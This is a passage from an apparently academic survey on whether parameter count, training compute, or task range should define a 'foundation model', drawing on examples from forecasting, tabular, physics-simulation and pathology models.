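It is hard to decide what a test based on training data should count. Parameter count seems to avoid this problem, because developers fix the number when they design a model and anyone with the code can calculate it. It also seems to correlate with the abilities that made foundation models famous. Some authors therefore hold that a model below a certain size is not a foundation model, whatever its data and uses.

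### The case for a threshold

The main evidence for using parameter count as a test comes from language models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and Bommasani and colleagues credit its size for this. A model with that ability can serve people who have neither the data nor the skill to fine-tune it. If such abilities tend to arrive with size, a regulator can use a model's planned parameter count to anticipate them before there is a model to test.

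OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on far more text than GPT-2, so size was not the only change between them. A small model can also learn from examples. The second version of TabPFN, the model for tables, has about 7 million parameters, and Grinsztajn and colleagues describe what the TabPFN models do with the known rows of a table as in-context learning. But TabPFN's developers trained it specifically to do this, and it works only on tables, whereas GPT-3 acquired the ability as a by-product and could use it on translation, arithmetic and much else. Size is therefore a better guide to unplanned, wide-ranging abilities than to in-context learning itself.

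Parameter counts are also hard to check. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, audited 16 official code repositories for small forecasting models and found discrepancies of up to 289 times in reported parameter counts. One smaller discrepancy comes from how complex numbers are counted. Each consists of two ordinary numbers, so a published table gives the FITS model 840 parameters where the code has 1,680. The size of FITS also depends on the lengths of its inputs and forecasts, and longer ones can raise the count to 21,024.

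Sources also disagree about the size of larger models. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) gives 36 million parameters for Moirai 2.0, a forecasting model from Salesforce, while *Reverso* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 11 million. The two papers may be describing different versions. A regulator could remove most of this confusion by setting a counting convention and asking for the code, and a factor of two matters only for models near the threshold. For everyone else, secrecy is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size when it released the model in 2023, so outsiders could not count its parameters.

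### Seven million and 350 million

Hamid Tizhoosh, a Mayo Clinic researcher who works on tissue images, explicitly distinguished foundation models from smaller models in an article for the Digital Pathology Association, online by September 2023. According to a figure caption, DenseNet, with 7 million parameters, "is not a foundation model", while BERT, with 350 million, and ChatGPT, with 1.5 billion, are. He describes foundation models as "large-scale (very deep) language models" that serve as a backbone for many applications.

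Tizhoosh's two examples, DenseNet and BERT, differ about fiftyfold in parameter count, and Tizhoosh does not say where between them the boundary lies. Many encoders for tissue images fall in that gap. The examples also differ in other ways, since DenseNet is not a transformer and its designers trained it on labelled photographs. Classifying the two models by architecture alone, or by use of labels alone, would give the same result, so the comparison cannot show that size is what matters. Tizhoosh also wants very large and diverse training data and, for conversational models, a transformer, so size is one criterion among several.

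The figure for ChatGPT looks like a mistake, since Bommasani and colleagues give 1.5 billion as the count for GPT-2. This barely affects the argument, because GPT-3 and its successors would pass any threshold that BERT passes. Tizhoosh was urging pathologists to be patient and collect far more data before claiming to have a foundation model. The statement makes sense as a warning against giving familiar small networks a grander name, but to work as a definition it needs a number and a reason for that number.

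### Objections to any fixed number

The Stanford definition sets no minimum parameter count. Defenders of a threshold can reply that meanings change and that a field may define a vague term more precisely for its own use. They can also point to Stanford HAI's glossary, which now treats billions of parameters as typical. But they still have to explain why they chose one threshold rather than another.

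A threshold of one billion parameters would exclude two of the three models that the 2021 report used as examples. BERT has about 350 million parameters on Tizhoosh's figure, and every version of CLIP that OpenAI released has well under a billion. Lowering the threshold to 100 million would admit CLIP and even the smaller version of BERT, which has about 110 million. But it would also split the first generation of Moirai, whose three sizes have 14, 91 and 311 million parameters. Only the largest would count as a foundation model, although all three do the same job. Defenders can fairly say that every threshold separates similar cases, as a voting age does, and that people accept this when the number tracks something important. The main disagreement is over whether parameter count tracks anything important enough to justify a threshold.

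A fixed parameter threshold also goes out of date. GPT-2's size was remarkable in 2019, but GPT-3 was far larger a year later. Forecasting models now vary widely in size. In the abstract of their review, Laglil and colleagues say these models have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, but they later describe one family that starts at 1 million and a model with 8.3 billion.

Lawmakers could raise the parameter threshold every year, or tie it to the largest models of the day. Either change would account for growth in model size, but newer models are sometimes smaller than the ones they replace. Google's forecasting model TimesFM went from 500 million parameters in version 2.0 to 200 million in version 2.5, and its error on GIFT-Eval, a standard forecasting benchmark, fell from 0.758 to 0.705 in Fu and colleagues' comparison. Under a relative threshold, BERT would also eventually lose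 the foundation model label even though it had not changed.

#### Total and active parameters

In an ordinary network, called dense, every input passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model instead contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each piece of input to only a few of them. In simplified form, with *s* shared parameters and *E* experts of *e* parameters each, of which the router picks *k*:

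total = s + E × e

active = s + k × e

A model might have 1 billion shared parameters and 64 experts of 100 million each, and use two of the experts for any given piece of input. It has 7.4 billion parameters in total, of which 1.2 billion are active for that input. It would meet a threshold of 5 billion only if the threshold applied to total parameters.

Timer-S1, a forecasting model from 2026, is built this way. Laglil and colleagues give its total as 8.3 billion parameters and explain that the model sends each stretch of the input series to a small subset of experts, which keeps it efficient to run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total but uses about 37 billion for each token.

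Legislators could fix the rule by specifying whether it means total or active parameters, but they would first have to decide what the size test is for. The total count determines how much memory a model needs and roughly indicates how much it can store, so legislators worried about what a model might have learned would use that. The active count determines how much calculation each token takes, which makes it the better choice if the concern is running costs.

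#### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher. In BERT's fill-the-gap task, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every word *w*:

error = −Σ p(w | teacher) × ln p(w | student)

The list carries more information than the single right answer. For "I like ___ sprouts", a teacher might give "Brussels" a probability of 0.6 and "bean" 0.3, so the student learns from one sentence that both fit and that most other words do not.

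DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released in 2019, has 66 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the version of BERT it was trained to imitate. Its developers reported that it kept 97% of BERT's score on a test of language understanding. A threshold of 100 million parameters would include BERT and exclude DistilBERT, although people use the two for the same kinds of work.

Defenders of the size test can answer that the student model got its ability from a larger model, which someone still had to build. This is true, and the student often falls further behind the larger model on tasks its training did not cover. But the larger model's role in producing that ability does not justify a parameter threshold, which measures the size of the finished student.

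A count can also include parameters that contribute little. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) uses eight medical datasets to compare the full 24-layer TabPFN-3 with a version that uses half the layers. No score changed by more than 0.003 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the diabetes data, the score went from 0.842 to 0.841. A rule based on size would treat the two versions as different even though they perform almost equally well on these datasets.

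### Equal size, unequal training

Two models with the same number of parameters may have had very different amounts of training. For a dense transformer, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens that the model processes in training, including repeats. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

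Suppose one developer trains a model of a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and another trains a model of the same size on 2 trillion:

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

The second model has had a hundred times as much training, which its parameter count does not reflect. A larger model can even take less compute to train than a smaller one. A model with ten billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of what the small model takes when trained on 2 trillion tokens.

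Compute tracks what developers paid more closely than parameter count does, because it reflects the length of training. It is also a better measure for mixture-of-experts models, because the *N* in the formula is then the number of active parameters. Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count instead would overstate its compute about eighteenfold. Developers can estimate both compute and parameter count before training starts, but compute is harder to check afterwards. Anyone with the finished model can count its parameters, but they need the developer's records to know how long it trained.

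The formula fits dense transformers but can fail badly for other designs, such as networks that apply the same few parameters repeatedly to different parts of the input. Ait Yahia and colleagues write that few parameters "do not imply little computation" and give the example of SSCNN, a forecasting model with about 5,000 parameters in its smaller configurations. Its developers report that it needs more operations than iTransformer, a competing transformer-based model.

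Training compute is also an imperfect measure of a model's ability. The figure for a distilled model usually leaves out the teacher's training. Because designs have improved, the same compute produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2021. A model can also perform better after training by calculating for longer on each problem. Grinsztajn and colleagues offer a mode for TabPFN-3 that does this, and it widens the model's lead over other developers' models on the TabArena benchmark.

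Neither parameter count nor training compute measures the breadth of the data or the range of tasks. A developer could use 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train a billion-parameter model only on temperature readings from one weather station. The model would match many language models in size and training compute, but it might be good for only one task.

### Foundation models with a few million parameters

Researchers regularly use the label for models that would fail every threshold above. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) gives exact parameter counts for one example, TabPFN. The first version has 25,821,706 parameters. The second performs better with 7,244,554, almost exactly the size of the DenseNet that Tizhoosh ruled out. The third has 53 million for predicting categories and 58 million for predicting quantities, still well below BERT.

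When Grinsztajn and colleagues released TabPFN-3 in May 2026, it outperformed every other model on TabArena in a single pass, including models that had been tuned and combined. It also beat decision-tree methods tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns. But *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* reports that XGBoost, a tree-based method, beats TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and also leading on eICU. These comparisons provide little evidence about size, because tree-based methods have no parameter count comparable to a neural network's.

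Forecasting gives a clearer test because the competing models are mostly neural networks of very different sizes. In *Tiny Time Mixers (TTMs)*, Ekambaram, Jati and colleagues (2024) presented IBM models with 1, 4 and 5 million parameters. A TTM cuts a series, such as hourly electricity use, into short stretches. It then uses small networks to mix values within each stretch and then across stretches, which takes far less calculation than comparing every stretch with every other one, as a transformer would. Different layers work with stretches of different lengths, and the model receives a marker for how often the data were recorded. Pretraining took 24 to 30 hours on six graphics processors.

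Ekambaram and colleagues tested the models, without fine-tuning, on series they had kept out of pretraining. On average, the one-million-parameter version had 15% lower error than the 200-million-parameter TimesFM and 4% lower error than the 311-million-parameter Moirai, the largest of the Moirai models. The middle-sized Moirai was 1% better than the TTM. The TTM's error was 18% lower than that of the largest Chronos, an Amazon model with 709 million parameters. Chronos was so slow that this comparison used only the last stretch of each test series. On an ordinary processor, a batch of forecasts took the TTM about a hundredth of a second and Chronos nearly 40 minutes.

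The developers ran these tests themselves, comparing TTM with the large models of 2024. The TTM family has continued to perform reasonably well. Laglil and colleagues found its latest version, TTM-R3, in fifth place among pretrained models on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard on 9 April 2026. The family now ranges from 1 to 36 million parameters, while Chronos 2, which ranked first, has 120 million.

Their small size makes TTMs less flexible in some ways. Developers pretrain each TTM for a particular forecast length, and using it for another length means cutting its forecast short or feeding its output back in. Nevertheless, IBM Developer, the company's site for programmers, calls TTM a "compact time-series foundation model" and puts it at fewer than a million parameters.

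Fu and colleagues built an even smaller model, Reverso, in three versions with 200,000, 550,000 and 2.6 million parameters. The largest scores 0.706 on GIFT-Eval, where lower is better, about the same as TimesFM-2.5 (0.705) and slightly better than Xihe-Max (0.711), which has 1.5 billion parameters. Reverso does best on long series, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models still do better on short ones.

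Some researchers who count small models as foundation models still write size into their definitions. Laglil and colleagues, citing the Stanford report, define a foundation model for forecasting as "a large-scale model", but they include TTM. Fu and colleagues call such models "large-scale neural networks" in a paper that introduces one with 200,000 parameters. In practice, they decide what counts by whether a model was pretrained on varied series and whether it works on series it was not trained on.

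### Whether size defines the class and whether size helps

More parameters can make a foundation model better even if size is no part of what makes it a foundation model, just as height helps a basketball player but does not define one. People who conclude from the success of small models that size does not matter are confusing these two issues. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues treat breadth as the defining trait, but they still credit GPT-3 with showing how scale could unlock abilities nobody had anticipated.

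Fu and colleagues' comparison on GIFT-Eval lets readers check the second claim, because several developers released the same design in more than one size.

| Family | Smallest version | Error | Largest version | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverso | 0.2 million | 0.757 | 2.6 million | 0.706 |
| Kairos | 10 million | 0.753 | 50 million | 0.742 |
| Xihe | 9.5 million | 0.766 | 1.5 billion | 0.711 |
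| YingLong | 6 million | 0.880 | 300 million | 0.798 |
| Moirai, first generation | 14 million | 0.946 | 311 million | 0.875 |

In every family the largest version has the lowest error, so size helps, but the gains are small relative to the added parameters. Xihe's error falls by about 7% while its parameter count grows almost 160 times. Differences in design and training matter more than size. Moirai 2.0, which Fu and colleagues list at 11 million parameters, scores 0.728. That is 17% better than the largest first-generation Moirai, which is about 28 times as large.

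The table shows why parameter count is a poor way to compare models from different developers, though it is informative about models that share a design and training data. The table also covers only forecasting. Language models have to store facts about the world as well as patterns, so they benefit more from extra parameters than a model of daily and weekly cycles does. Nobody has produced a language model with 2.6 million parameters that performs as well as one with 1.5 billion across the usual range of tasks.

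IBM's releases suggest that the company accepts both points. IBM Research released TTM-R3 in 2026 alongside two other forecasting models, which Fu and colleagues list at 18 million and 260 million parameters. IBM would have had no reason to build the largest model if it thought size was useless.

More parameters can also make a model harder to adapt, and foundation models are meant to be adapted. Laglil and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Chronos 2 and TTM-R3 on the datasets in GIFT-Eval. On the small datasets, fine-tuning raised Chronos 2's error from 0.423 to 0.577, probably because the model, with its 120 million parameters, overfitted the few examples available. The error of the smaller TTM-R3 hardly changed, from 0.494 to 0.492.

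Without fine-tuning, though, Chronos 2 had the lower error on small, medium and large datasets. Laglil and colleagues caution against reading too much into such comparisons because both models had trained on part of the benchmark's training data. They also used the same training settings throughout, and a fine-tuning procedure that adjusts far fewer parameters did improve Chronos 2 on the medium and large datasets. A forecaster who has little data and doesn't want to fine-tune would still have reason to pick the larger model.

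## Range of downstream tasks: what counts as a task and as adaptation

No version of the definition explains how to count downstream tasks, so the count depends on what makes two tasks distinct, how much adaptation a tester allows, how well the adapted model must perform, and whether the model must have been shown to adapt or only built to do so. Two people can therefore agree on all of a model's test results and still disagree about whether its range of tasks is wide.

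### Ten datasets, three questions, one kind of answer

Suppose a developer pretrains an encoder on chest X-rays and fine-tunes it on ten labelled datasets from ten hospitals. Five are labelled for pneumonia, three for tuberculosis, and two for an enlarged heart. This is ten tasks if we count datasets, three if we count medical questions, and one if we count kinds of output, because every dataset calls for a yes-or-no judgement about a whole image. Ten is the number most likely to appear in the abstract, even though the encoder has not been tried on anything that needs a different kind of output, such as outlining a lung or predicting survival.

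Which count is useful depends on the intended use. The results from ten sites are relevant to a hospital that needs to know whether the encoder will work on its own scanner. The results on three diseases are more relevant to a clinic that wants to screen for a fourth. A researcher who needs to outline tumours learns little from any of these results.

McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, treat a task as a function that assigns a probability to each possible label for any given input. Two tasks are distinct if their functions differ. In their example, predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 7 days is a different task from predicting whether the patient will return within 30. A patient who returns on day 20 is a "no" for the first and a "yes" for the second. By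 this rule, detecting pneumonia at five hospitals is one task if all five would label any given X-ray the same way, even if they treat very different patients, but more than one if they diagnose pneumonia by different standards.

The rule is precise, but it counts small variations as distinct tasks. Predicting return within 7 days, within 8 days and so on up to 30 gives 24 tasks, and a model that estimates the day of return can do them all. A long list of tasks is therefore weak evidence of range unless the tasks differ in some way that matters to users.

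### How much adaptation to allow

McDermott and colleagues are interested in models that need no further training. They call this ability "any-task inference" and define a model that has it as a procedure

P: (input *x*, task *t*) → a probability for each label

that works for every task in a stated set. GPT-3 qualifies because a user can describe the task in the prompt. TabPFN qualifies because the known rows of a table show it what to predict. McDermott and colleagues leave out BERT, which people normally fine-tune, although they note that models of its kind could in theory work without fine-tuning. They present these models as a subset of foundation models, so they do not contradict Stanford, which counted BERT.

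The choice between prompting and fine-tuning changes what a model can do even in theory. In *On the Power of Foundation Models*, Yuan (2022) considers an ideal model that has learned its pretraining task perfectly. Yuan uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through their relations to one another, to prove that a prompt can make this model solve a task only if the task is "representable". Roughly, this means that some possible prompt's relations to all the inputs already match the task's correct answers. With enough data and computing power, fine-tuning can solve any task that depends only on the structure learned in pretraining, whether or not the task is representable.

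One of Yuan's examples is a model pretrained to tell whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This pretraining doesn't guarantee that a prompt could get the model to name or outline what is in the picture. Fine-tuning could do more, but Yuan calls the result for fine-tuning a raw upper bound, and in practice developers usually fine-tune with a small network and limited data. Fine-tuning also can't recover information that pretraining never captured.

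Preparing the data is a less obvious kind of adaptation. In *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems*, Roy, Tripura and colleagues (2026) found that they had wrongly scaled the coordinates they gave to a rival model. Correcting the scaling cut the model's error on a fluid-flow problem from 59.21% to 2.195%, with no change to the network. Someone judging by the first figure would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

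### Performance and proof

A model can accept a task and do it badly. McDermott and colleagues deliberately set no minimum performance, so a model that returns the same prediction for every task still counts as capable of any-task inference. That is reasonable in a mathematical definition of a model's inputs and outputs, and they analyse model errors separately, but it would be a poor rule for a hospital choosing software.

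A tester who wants a minimum standard could require the model to beat guessing, beat the same network without pretraining, or match the best model built for that one task. The last standard is demanding, and comparisons with simpler models often depend on it. McDermott and colleagues point out that the best possible foundation model cannot outperform the best possible single-task model on that model's own task. Any advantage must come from practical limits, the most familiar being a shortage of labelled examples.

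Authors also differ on whether adaptability needs proof. The review *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) lists adaptability as a criterion and requires the evaluation to demonstrate it on specialized tasks after fine-tuning. It attributes its criteria to the Stanford report, which asked only that a model *can* be adapted. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a survey of how scientists use these models, stays closer to the Stanford definition. It defines a foundation model as a pretrained model that takes substantial investment to develop but "can be efficiently adapted and reused", and keeps 1,629 of 2,100 candidates on that basis.

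If a model must be proven adaptable to many tasks to qualify, a new model would fail at release and might pass a year later without having changed, because other people had found uses for it. Accepting the developer's intention avoids this problem but lets developers label their own models as foundation models. A sensible compromise is to require a few demonstrations at release, though someone then has to decide how many are needed and how varied they should be.

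### A permissive definition from particle physics

Hallin (2025), in *Foundation models for high-energy physics*, the first review of the subject, takes a broad view of what counts as a task and as adaptation. Hallin quotes the Stanford definition, remarks that it essentially describes transfer learning, and notes that physicists disagree about what a model must be able to do to qualify. Hallin then sets three conditions. The developers must have pretrained the model on a large amount of data with the explicit aim of creating a representation that other tasks can build on. They must have fine-tuned it for a different downstream task, which can be the same type of task on a new dataset. And it must do better on that task than the same model without the pretrained representation.

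Hallin does not require self-supervision, the ability to work from few or no examples, more than one type of data, or any minimum number or variety of tasks. Dropping self-supervision makes particular sense in particle physics, where high-quality simulations produce labeled collisions, so physicists can do supervised training on a very large scale.

The third condition is a measurement, which the Stanford definition lacks. For a task *t* and a fixed set of labelled examples, it can be written as

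gain(*t*) = score from pretrained start − score from untrained start

Both scores must come from the same network design and the same labelled data, or the difference will reflect something other than pretraining. Here are some invented results for the chest X-ray encoder with 200 labelled images per question, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Question | Pretrained start | Untrained start | Gain |
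|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.74 | +0.10 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.79 | 0.76 | +0.03 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.02 |

The average gain is about 0.04. The encoder meets Hallin's third condition on the pneumonia result alone, and the loss on enlarged hearts does not count against it. A stricter reader could require a gain on every question, and this encoder would fail that test. If both versions scored 0.92 on pneumonia with 20,000 labelled images, the gain there would be zero, and the encoder would meet the condition only when labels are few.

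Real models behave much like this. In *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading*, Rautela, Most and colleagues (2026) tested Poseidon and MORPH, two models of physical systems pretrained mainly on fluids, on shock waves passing through layered materials and on cracks spreading through tungsten. They divided the error of a network trained from scratch by the error of the fine-tuned one, so a ratio above 1 favours pretraining. The ratio peaked at only about 2, with small training sets, and shrank as they added data. For MORPH on cracks, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning.

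A model can benefit from pretraining and still not be the best choice. On the shock-wave problem, pretraining clearly helped Poseidon when data were scarce, but MORPH trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned Poseidon at every training-set size that Rautela and colleagues tried.

Roy and colleagues made a similar comparison using models whose central part (the core) had either pretrained or random weights. The models included MORPH and their own GEODE, which connects a shared core to a separate input and output interface for each task. The ratios below are again the error with random weights divided by the error with pretrained ones.

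| Model and task | Part trained on the task | Error, pretrained core | Error, random core | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, flow in a cavity | interface only | 4.74% | 35.78% | 7.5 |
| MORPH, flow in a cavity | whole model | 1.15% | 1.09% | 0.94 |
| GEODE, heat exchanger, 1% of data | interface only | 5.88% | 7.50% | 1.3 |
| GEODE, heat exchanger, 10% of data | interface only | 1.32% | 1.37% | 1.04 |
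| GEODE, heat exchanger, all data | interface only | 0.719% | 0.790% | 1.1 |
| GEODE, reactor coolant channel, all data | interface only | 0.121% | 4.52% | 37 |

The benefit of pretraining MORPH depended on the form of adaptation. With the core frozen, pretraining cut the error by a factor of more than seven. When Roy and colleagues trained the whole model, the random start did slightly better, so MORPH would fail Hallin's third condition on this task. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. The ratio of 37 is also less impressive than it looks, because training with a random core usually got stuck at predicting a nearly constant temperature level but reached an error of 0.160% in one of three runs.

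Hallin's definition admits very different models. Several work on jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. OmniLearn can classify jets from different detectors, generate simulated ones and search for anomalies. Particle Transformer and L-GATr only classify jets. Their developers pretrained them to sort jets into types, then fine-tuned them to do the same on other datasets. L-GATr's developers never claimed to have built a foundation model, but Hallin includes it because it meets the criteria. Including it stretches the first condition, since Hallin also says that the developers of both models aimed to improve classification, not to attempt other tasks.

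Almost any successful transfer learning would qualify under Hallin's interpretation, even the object detector that Malik's group built in 2014, provided its pretraining helped. The term would then cover nothing that "pretrained model" did not already cover, and readers would learn little about a model's range from seeing the term applied to it. Hallin has a good reason for this breadth, however, because a review of a young field loses more by leaving out a relevant approach than by including a narrow one. Hallin also says openly that the interpretation is generous.

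Hallin's permissive definition is stricter than Stanford's in one respect, because it requires a model to have shown a gain on at least one task. It also requires fine-tuning, which McDermott and colleagues' definition rules out. A model that people have only prompted could therefore meet McDermott and colleagues' definition but not Hallin's, while BERT meets Hallin's but not theirs.

### A strict definition from computational science

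Computational scientists simulate physical systems such as air flowing over a wing or heat spreading through metal. They usually solve partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how quantities change across space and time. In *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers in this field have been too quick to call their models foundation models.

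Choi and colleagues use the finite element method, which engineers have used for decades, as their standard of comparison. It divides an object into small pieces, approximates the solution on each with simple functions, and joins the pieces together. The same software can handle a bridge or an engine part once the user changes the shape, materials and other inputs. Because the method does not learn from data, they do not count it as a foundation model, but they think a foundation model should be about as widely useful.

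They therefore define a foundation model in computational science as one that learns from data on a broad range of applications or physical systems and serves as a reusable base. It must generalize widely across scientific problems, computational domains (the shapes and grids on which the equations are solved), tasks and physical conditions. It must do this without retraining from scratch or any change to its structure, though a little fine-tuning is acceptable. The tasks include predicting how a system will behave, working backwards from measurements to unknown causes, and controlling a system.

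Choi and colleagues say that many papers call a model a foundation model without showing that it can handle different physical systems, adapt efficiently to new shapes or boundary conditions, or predict beyond the region and period covered by its training data. They fear that this will make the term meaningless and weaken rigour in a field that depends on reproducible and physically valid results. They also fear that it will confuse benchmarking, because readers cannot tell what kind of generalization a score represents. They do not count how many papers misuse the term, so their evidence for how common the problem is comes from the handful of examples they discuss.

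Two of Choi and colleagues' examples are neural operators, networks that learn to turn one function into another, such as the starting state of a fluid into its later state. One group used DeepONet, a neural operator, to speed up a conventional solver for waves scattering off objects, and called the network a foundation model because it worked for objects of different shapes. Choi and colleagues reply that it only assists another solver and that nobody has shown it working on other problems. This is their most convincing verdict, since the model performs only one task.

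Their verdict on the Fourier neural operator is more mixed. Another group had pretrained one on three types of equation and fine-tuned it for new cases. Choi and colleagues credit that work for training on varied data and reusing the model without changing its structure, but they consider its range too narrow, because all three types are linear elliptic equations, and think adapting it takes too many resources.

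They also reject Poseidon, saying that nobody has demonstrated its reuse across tasks, boundary conditions or differently shaped domains. The evidence they cite, *Geometry Matters* (Rabeh, Herron and colleagues, 2025), does not support this. It compared several kinds of model on steady flow around complicated objects. Choi and colleagues later complain that Poseidon was tested only on steady flow. That is true of this benchmark, but the model's own paper, *Poseidon*, reports tests on 15 downstream tasks. According to Rautela and colleagues, these include wave propagation, a reaction–diffusion equation and flow around an aerofoil, although the developers had pretrained the model only on two families of fluid equations.

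Poseidon might still fail the strict definition for better reasons. Two families of fluid equations are arguably not a broad range of physical systems, and its developers fine-tuned it for each new task. The version that Rautela and colleagues used also accepts only four fields on a grid of 128 by 128 points. To test it on shock waves, they had to copy one density field four times and shrink it to fit. The network's structure stayed the same, but an engineer who needs fine detail might not call this adaptation without modification.

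#### Whether any model passes

Choi and colleagues allow that a model meeting their definition may already exist, but none of the published models they review fully meets it. They admit that such a model is hard to build because a single simulation can contain millions or even trillions of values, fine-tuning on such data takes a lot of computation, and the field has no large shared dataset that spans many kinds of physics.

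Their proposed route is their own data-driven finite element method, DD-FEM. Like the standard finite element method, it assembles small pieces, but it replaces the standard functions on each piece with functions learned from simulations. It then solves the governing equations for the whole assembly. In one test, learned pieces of a lattice let them simulate the full structure more than 1,000 times faster than the conventional method, with an error below 1%. In another, they trained on simple wave-like heat sources and got an error of about 0.7% on a spiral source unlike any in training.

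These are good results, but they come from separate sets of learned pieces, each built for its own problem. Only one set was tested on more than one type of equation. That test covered two equations, both in the set's training data, and the average errors were about 6% and 1%. Choi and colleagues still judge that DD-FEM satisfies the key criteria, though they stress that it is a framework rather than a single method. This makes the comparison uneven, because they assess other groups' work by what particular trained models have done, but assess their own partly by what the framework would allow.

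They also apply their criteria unevenly. Their definition calls respect for physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, only "desirable", but they count its absence against nearly every model they review. DD-FEM does well on this criterion because it solves the physical equations directly. They acknowledge that other definitions are possible, and they list the role of physical laws among the questions they want the field to debate.

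Roy and colleagues take a middle position. They observe that in engineering, any model trained on several datasets at once can appear to meet the Stanford definition, so they add six requirements that experiments can test. One pretrained core must serve every task, and the tasks must differ in their physics, kinds of input and output shapes. Adding a task must require training only a small part of the model and must not disturb earlier tasks. The pretrained core must help more than one with random weights, and the developers must compare the model with specialized ones and report any loss of accuracy.

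Roy and colleagues judge that GEODE meets five of the requirements but only part of the sixth, because specialized models are more accurate on three of its five tasks. They give Poseidon full credit for covering different physics, which is hard to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' verdict. Roy and colleagues also wrote the test and built the model that does best on it, though they say the requirements are not a universal definition. Their comparison with a random core is the most useful part because other researchers can apply it to any model whose parameters they can download.

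### Wide within a field or across fields

Some of Choi and colleagues' verdicts depend more on whether they look for breadth within a field or across fields than on what a model can do. MACE-MP-0 is a model of atoms and the forces between them, trained on more than 150,000 inorganic crystals. Researchers have used it without retraining for solids, liquids, gases and chemical catalysts. Choi and colleagues praise its exceptional generalization in atomistic modelling but list its failure to work outside that area as a limitation. They say much the same of a model for satellite images that can map floods and burn scars, fill in areas hidden by cloud and identify crops. They call it one of the most complete examples of a "domain-specific foundation model" in Earth science, even though their definition requires generalization across scientific problems.

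The two readings of "wide" give different answers for the same model. If specialists in satellite imaging agree on a list of 15 useful tasks and a model does 12 of them well, it covers 80% of the list. If a wider list has 15 tasks from each of ten scientific fields, the same model covers 12 of 150, or 8%.

The argument for measuring the range of tasks within one field is that many applications in that field can come to rely on one model, which is called homogenization, whether or not the model also works in other fields. Researchers in other parts of AI already accept this reading. Choi and colleagues themselves call SAM a foundation model, although it works only on images.

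This reading is weak because anyone can make a model look broad by defining its field narrowly enough. In McDermott and colleagues' framework, a model that predicts a fixed list of medical outcomes counts as capable of any task if the stated set of tasks contains only those outcomes. They even allow a set of one task, which they call valid but "neither interesting nor useful". They respond that any claim about a foundation model should specify the set of tasks it covers. The chest X-ray encoder would then be described as a model for three yes-or-no questions, and readers could judge whether that is broad.

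Measuring the range of tasks across fields prevents this kind of shrinking, but it favours language models. People write about law, medicine and cookery in the same language, so a language model can move between these fields without a new kind of input. A model trained on simulations lacks this advantage, because stress in a metal beam and radiation in the atmosphere are different quantities on different grids. A cross-field rule would therefore exclude most scientific models partly because of the form of their data.

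The boundaries between fields are also a matter of judgement. GEODE's tasks include the flow of a fluid, the dose of cosmic radiation around the globe and the stress in a piece of metal. Roy and colleagues treat these all as part of energy and radiation engineering, so they describe GEODE as a model for one domain. A physicist could just as well say that it spans the fields of fluid mechanics, radiation transport and solid mechanics.

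The 2021 definition requires a wide range of tasks but does not specify whether they must span more than one field. Choi and colleagues also leave this open, asking other researchers whether a model that handles only fluids, or only solids, could still qualify if it were general and reusable enough within that area.

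## Pathology: large and small models under one name

Researchers who work on tissue images generally call a model a foundation model if it serves many tasks in pathology, the study of disease in tissue, even if it is useless elsewhere. They disagree about the size and training data required. Pathology models called foundation models range from 1.2 million to 1.9 billion parameters, and in 2023 a group at the Mayo Clinic reported that two small networks had beaten three well-known foundation models at matching patients.

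### From glass slide to prediction

A laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices, mounts a slice on glass and stains it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification. The whole-slide image can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, far too large for an encoder to process at once, so software cuts it into small square tiles and discards those that show only bare glass.

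The number of tiles depends on the magnification. If each pixel covers 0.25 µm (thousandths of a millimetre), an image of that size shows a square 25 millimetres across. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) used tiles 256 µm wide, so such a slide would yield at most about 9,500 of them. *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models* (Campanella, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a finer resolution of 0.5 µm per pixel, at which a 224-pixel tile is only 112 µm wide and the same slide would yield up to 50,000.

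The encoder then turns each tile *i* into an embedding *z*ᵢ. The embeddings that Neidlinger and colleagues compared contain 384 to 1,536 numbers each, so a slide with 9,500 tiles becomes a table of 3.6 to 14.6 million numbers.

Most pathology foundation models stop there, without a diagnosis. To get one, researchers add an aggregator, a small network that combines the tile embeddings into a single embedding for the slide. The usual kind computes a weighted average:

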